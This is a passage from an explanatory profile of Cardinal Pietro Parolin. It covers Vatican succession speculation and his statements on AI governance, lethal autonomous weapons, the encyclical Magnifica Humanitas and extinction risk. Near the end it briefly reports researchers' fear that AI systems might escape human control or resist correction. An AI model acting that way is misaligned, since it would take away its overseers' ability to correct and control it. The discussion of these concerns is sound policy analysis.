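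The remark, which used the Italian verb *rimodulare*, caused a stir. The full sentence was doubly conditional and close to a truism, but as a headline it sounded as if the pope's most senior aide was raising the possibility of a reduced papacy three days into a hospital stay. Il Giornale reported that some people in the Vatican were already guessing that Leo might bring forward a meeting of cardinals from June to January.

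The next day, at a conference on fertility at the Catholic University, Parolin backed away from his earlier remarks. He told reporters he had no precise information on whether Leo would change his travel plans. When they asked about readjusting the pontificate, he said, "I really can't interpret," according to a report by the news agency AGI carried in Zazoom's *Il Papa rimodulerà il pontificato Parolin precisa le sue parole* (2026).

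Il Giornale reported that Parolin also said he had meant the pope's coming trip to Latin America. AGI's report does not include this clarification, and InfoVaticana attributes it to il Giornale alone. It is still plausible, because Parolin had called the trip "long and demanding" in the same conversation, and EWTN News' *Cardinal Parolin* (2026) led with his point that the trip now depended on the doctors. But "pontificate" is an odd word for a trip, and the most likely explanation may be that he answered a question about the pope's health too loosely.

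Spuntoni called the remark unfortunate and wrote that prelates and Vatican-watchers all found it inopportune. Some, he added, also complained that Parolin attended too many conferences and talked too much to journalists. But the Catholic weekly Famiglia Cristiana defended him under the headline *Parolin e la notizia che non c’è* ("Parolin and the news story that isn't there"), arguing that he had spoken with extreme caution and that a row had grown out of a few stock phrases.

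That same week, Archbishop Paolo Rudelli, the Substitute, went to the hospital to work with Leo instead of Parolin. Il Giornale itself explained that Leo probably had instructions that needed immediate action, which go to the Substitute, so this may not have been another snub.

#### Talk of a successor

On 21 October the American commentator Phil Lawler asked directly whether Leo might replace Parolin, in Catholic Culture's *Is a change looming for the Vatican’s second-in-command?*. His argument, which he presented as speculation, was mostly about timing. Every pope wants a Secretary of State who shares his ideas about governing the Church, and after eighteen months Leo might be ready to choose his own. Lawler thought the dean's election had been a reason to wonder, since the post's light duties would hardly have changed Parolin's schedule. But he also wrote that Leo had given no sign of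 dissatisfaction, and that Parolin's position had seemed secure until very recently.

Parolin is still Secretary of State, which is the main evidence against the theory that he is on his way out. Il Giornale's explanation is that Leo is not a man to humiliate people. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because each setback then counts as a sign of disfavour, while Parolin's survival in the most powerful job in the Curia is put down to Leo's courtesy. A pope who had lost confidence in his Secretary of State could replace him without humiliating anyone, particularly after thirteen years.

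Parolin's public work also continued much as before. On 5 November he previewed the Latin American trip, presenting Leo as a witness to unity and reconciliation, according to a Vatican News item carried in Zazoom's *Parolin* (2026). Leo recovered in time to leave for Uruguay, Argentina and Peru on 6 November, and the Holy See's *Viaggio Apostolico in Uruguay, Argentina e Perù* (2026) records the press conference he gave on the flight home from Lima ten days later. In early December InfoVaticana, an independent Catholic news site, still listed Parolin as Secretary of State.

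## What has he said about artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons?

Parolin has spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) at Catholic conferences, at the United Nations and to reporters. He has mostly repeated the same message, that people must keep making the decisions that matter and governments must agree on rules to ensure this.

In August 2026, Parolin told journalists in the southern Italian town of Oria that he was "not a technologist" and had only recently discovered AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Parolin: Artificial intelligence should serve humanity, not profit* (2026). He was astounded to get answers from something that seemed like a real person. His remark about discovering AI recently is odd, since he had given a lecture on four types of AI two years earlier. He probably meant that he had only just tried a chatbot, but the remark also suggests that he had help with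 the lecture.

### His own words and the pope's

Parolin's speeches at the UN state the official policy of the Holy See, whose diplomacy he directs. When he talks to Catholic groups or answers reporters, he speaks for himself, as far as a Secretary of State can. He also signs messages on behalf of the pope, which people sometimes quote as if the views were Parolin's.

On 10 July 2025, Parolin sent a message to the AI for Good Summit, a UN event in Geneva. He wrote parts of it in the first person, but the Vatican published it as *Message of the Holy Father, signed by the Cardinal Secretary of State* (2025). When the Holy See cited the message at the UN two months later, it named Leo XIV as the author. According to the message, AI can imitate some human reasoning but cannot reproduce moral discernment. Responsibility for the ethical use of AI lies first with the developers and managers of the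 systems, but users share it. The message also calls for coordinated local and global governance. Parolin has said similar things himself, but the message is evidence of Leo's position.

The same is true of the message he signed for the 2026 summit. According to it, troubling accounts of algorithms being misused and of people losing agency in critical areas helped prompt Leo's encyclical on AI.

### The speeches of 2024

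Parolin's longest treatment of the subject is *Cardinal Parolin Address to CAPP, June 2024*, a speech to Centesimus Annus Pro Pontifice, a Vatican foundation that promotes Catholic social teaching. He welcomed some results of AI, such as an antibiotic that researchers had found with its help. But he thought that automated decisions make it hard to establish who is accountable, and that AI could concentrate wealth and power in a few hands.

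Parolin wanted an international agreement, "at least in the form of a voluntary code of conduct", because, he said, most companies developing generative AI are based outside Europe and so escape the European Union's AI Act. In fact, the law also covers foreign companies that put their systems on the EU market. His broader argument still holds, because the EU cannot regulate what those companies do elsewhere.

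In September he addressed the foundation's American affiliate, CAPP-USA. The speech, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is shorter and more pointed about business. Parolin said that a few powerful corporations were gathering the resources, data and talent behind AI, and that this threatened democracy and global equality. He called for retraining and for help in changing jobs. On other matters he mostly raised questions, including who is responsible for a decision made with an AI system and what AI's energy use will do to the environment. (He had been more concrete in June, when he cited an estimate that training GPT-3 took 700,000 litres of fresh water for cooling and said that tracking the water use of big technology companies should be mandatory.)

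He also cited the Rome Call for AI Ethics as a concrete step by the Church. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican advisory body, launched this declaration in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Parolin summarized it as a call for AI to add to human creativity and not compete with it. Signing is voluntary, and nobody enforces the declaration.

In a statement to the UN Summit of the Future later that month, published by the Holy See (2024), Parolin called for a regulatory framework covering the whole life cycle of AI, including how companies build it and how people use it. He wanted the framework to address data protection, accountability, bias and effects on employment. In his *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Pietro Parolin* (2024) to the General Assembly on 28 September, he said that states should negotiate the framework and that it should be binding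 and apply to both civilian and military uses.

In about three months, Parolin went from asking for at least a voluntary code to asking for binding rules. The shift may reflect his audience more than a change of mind, because a speech to governments is the natural place to ask for a treaty. He has not said which body would enforce the rules or what would happen to a state that refused them.

According to Periódico Avenida (2025), Parolin also warned at a Vatican conference in March 2025 that children are at risk of cyberbullying, loss of privacy, addiction to AI and online exploitation. He asked governments and technology companies to work with schools, families and religious institutions on safeguards.

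### The argument against autonomous weapons

Parolin's most specific demands concern lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. The Holy See has campaigned on the issue since 2014. Parolin reminded CAPP-USA that in 2021 the Holy See had proposed an international body to oversee the ethics of military AI.

Parolin's argument starts from the premise that anyone deciding to kill has to judge whether this death, in these circumstances, is justified. He took the distinction between a choice and a decision from Pope Francis's speech to the G7 summit in June 2024. In the Holy See's Italian text (2024), Francis treats a decision as more strategic than a choice because it requires the practical evaluation that Greek philosophers called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. An algorithm can choose among options, but Parolin added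 in his June address that human judgment can weigh reasons a calculation may leave out, such as the common good and the value of every human life.

Parolin told CAPP-USA that machines lack the human capacity for moral judgment, yet can perform military functions "with deadly efficiency". If he is right on both points, a weapon that picks its own target kills a person without anyone having judged that this person may be killed, so the decision must stay with a human being. At the General Assembly, he quoted Francis on this point: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

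In his General Assembly speech of 26 September 2026, he put more weight on responsibility. According to InfoVaticana's *Parolin defiende ante la ONU la vida* (2026), he said it must always be possible to establish who designed, authorized and used a system, and who answers for its decisions. He also quoted Leo's encyclical to argue against leaving lethal force to "opaque or automated processes".

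The argument leaves open how much control is enough. A soldier who approves every target clearly has control, and a commander who releases a weapon over a battlefield, knowing roughly what it will attack, has some. In 2024 Parolin used the phrase "proper human control", which leaves unclear whether the commander's level of control would be sufficient.

#### A moratorium on use, or on development too?

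In the 2024 speech, Parolin said of autonomous weapons that the Holy See "reiterates the urgent need for a moratorium on their use". Taken literally, a moratorium on use would still let states design, test and stockpile them.

Other Holy See diplomats have asked for more. In September 2023, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, Parolin's subordinate, called for a pause on lethal autonomous weapons while states negotiated an agreement (The Star, *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules*, 2023). Addressing the Security Council on 25 September 2025 (Independent Catholic News, *Statement by Archbishop Gallagher at UN Security Council Debate on AI*), he asked for an immediate moratorium on "the development or use" of these weapons (Holy See, 2025). Three weeks later, Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, the Holy See's representative at the UN, delivered a *Statement by the Holy See* (2025) to the General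 Assembly's disarmament committee, urging all states to back a binding treaty by 2026 that would prohibit the weapons and so prevent their development and use.

The difference matters because a government that has already paid for a weapon and trained its forces on it has a strong reason to keep it. But Parolin probably did not intend a narrower policy. Just before his own call, he had quoted Francis, who wanted states to reconsider the "development and use" of such weapons and ultimately ban their use, and Parolin's wording may follow the end of that quotation. He had also told CAPP-USA that the Holy See wanted international rules to prevent the weapons' "uncontrolled development". Still, diplomats read such texts closely, and in the one he read to the General Assembly, he asked for less than his subordinates later did. InfoVaticana's account of his 2026 speech does not mention a moratorium.

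#### The case for such weapons

Someone can accept that machines have no conscience and still think they might fight more lawfully than people. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion, anger or a desire to avenge a friend. A machine feels none of these things, and it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot first to save himself. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued along these lines since the 2000s, and the United States told the UN talks in Geneva in 2018 that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties. If that is true, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

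A related argument is that states need no new treaty. The laws of war already require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, whatever weapon they use. It is already illegal to use a weapon in ways that fail those standards, and it seems strange to prohibit one that can meet them. Russia has long held that existing law is enough.

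Monsignor Daniel Pacho came closest to giving a reply from the Holy See in February 2026, when he spoke at the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent negotiating body in Geneva. He said that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, moral judgment disappears and so does "the burden of responsibility, dangerously lowering the threshold for conflict" (Crux, 2026). He asked for an immediate moratorium on their development and use.

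Part of this reply is that autonomous weapons might spare civilians in each battle and still cause more deaths overall, if governments that no longer risk their own soldiers go to war more readily. That is plausible, but nobody yet has the evidence to settle it. The point about responsibility is a stronger answer to the claim that existing law suffices. War-crimes law punishes people for what they intended or knowingly risked, and a commander may not have foreseen that a weapon would mistake a bus for a troop carrier. Defenders of these weapons can answer that the commander is responsible for releasing the weapon, but that argument works better for a reckless commander than for a careful one.

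The rest of the reply does not depend on consequences. Gallagher told the Security Council that replacing human judgment in matters of life and death crosses boundaries "that must never be breached", which means that even a weapon with a perfect record would be wrong. Anyone who judges weapons only by how many innocent people they kill will find the Holy See's position hard to accept, because it could mean preferring a human decision that kills more people to an automated one that kills fewer. Parolin has not addressed that case directly.

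#### The Geneva talks

By mid-2026, 130 states had expressed support for a binding instrument to prohibit or regulate autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). States were to consider whether to formally launch treaty negotiations at their meeting in Geneva that November.

A decision to draft rules meets only part of the Holy See's demands. The Holy See had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, and drafting only begins that work. It had also asked for a prohibition, but some of the 130 states may settle for regulation. The moratorium it sought would have suspended development and use in the meantime, and without one, states can acquire the weapons while they negotiate. Crux reported that in January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told American forces to build more AI and autonomy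 into their planning and experiments.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

On 25 May 2026, Leo published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on protecting the human person in the age of AI. On warfare, it says that lethal force must remain under effective human control and that responsibility must be clear at every stage, from the designers of a system to those who rely on it. Parolin moderated the presentation in the Vatican's Synod Hall, where the speakers included Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Leo said there that AI must be "disarmed", meaning freed from uses that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026).

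In his opening speech, *Discorso di apertura* (2026), Parolin compared the encyclical with *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on industrial labour. He saw one important difference in that the nineteenth-century Church could not always talk directly to the people driving industrial change, while today's Church is already in discussion with governments, universities and companies. He gave this as the reason for having someone from the AI industry on the platform.

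Parolin's main point in the speech, delivered in Italian, was that technical power now accumulates so fast that it risks outrunning the ability of institutions, "and even of individual conscience", to direct it. He called this asymmetry between technical power and moral wisdom "perhaps the most profound challenge" that the encyclical presents.

Parolin presented the idea as a reading of the encyclical, but he had held it for some time. He credited Romano Guardini, a twentieth-century Catholic theologian, with seeing that growing human power requires a matching maturity in governing it. In June 2024 he had already quoted Guardini's line that man "has power over things, but not yet over his own power". In 2026 he added a point about speed. If institutions are falling behind, good principles will not be enough, and somebody has to either strengthen the institutions or slow the technology down.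 Parolin did not choose between these in his speech. He closed that day by talking about forming consciences, so that people could use powerful tools without letting the tools dominate them.

The Vatican's own work on AI is not mainly Parolin's responsibility. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who leads the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, heads the Vatican's new AI commission. The commission first met on 17 June 2026 and includes four Vatican departments and three pontifical academies, according to the dicastery's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026).

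### "The future of humanity"

On 16 September 2026 Parolin spoke at a conference on faith, reason and AI in the Italian parliament. His remarks were more urgent than usual. He asked those involved to stop and reflect on the consequences of AI, called for common rules that everyone would help to make, and worried that some countries, which he did not name, "want to go it alone". The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI* quotes him as saying that "the future of humanity is really at stake here".

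A week before Parolin's remarks, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives by racing to build superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The Catholic Herald printed these statements alongside Parolin's, and the timing made his remarks sound like a warning about extinction. But in response to the industry's recent calls for regulation, Parolin said only that he hoped ethical reasoning lay behind them, which is closer to caution about the companies' motives than to agreement with their forecasts.

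In a message to a Rome conference on children and AI in November 2025, Parolin asked whether people would eventually cause "their own extinction" by creating artificial life, according to Vatican News. He also asked whether people would degenerate into "mere simulations" that no longer recognize human dignity. He clearly considers extinction a serious enough possibility to raise in public, but he raised it as a question and gave no probability, date or account of how it might happen.

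His other statements suggest that he has no settled view. In June 2024 he described a growing fear that machines would escape human control, but he presented it as part of a widespread anxiety, not as his own prediction. In the same speech he looked for a middle ground between "apocalyptic scenarios" and the belief that technology will save us. When he asks for human control, he usually means that people should make the important decisions and that law and politics should govern the technology. Researchers who worry about loss of control also fear that a system more capable than its makers might resist correction regardless of the law. Parolin has not discussed that problem in any detail.

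A week after the parliament conference, he told a UN meeting on AI and human development that technologies were advancing unpredictably and that it was necessary to "embrace the concept of limits". Orendain (2026), in *Vatican's top diplomat pushes 2-state solution, 'limits' on AI*, reported this as a call to limit the pace of AI development. The passage in Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin addresses UN meetings on AI, Declaration on Right to Development* is vaguer. Parolin said people must accept limits in order to judge technology well, but he did not propose a pause or a cap on what companies may build. He then warned that those with the most money and technical resources might impose "their own particular vision of reality" on everyone else.
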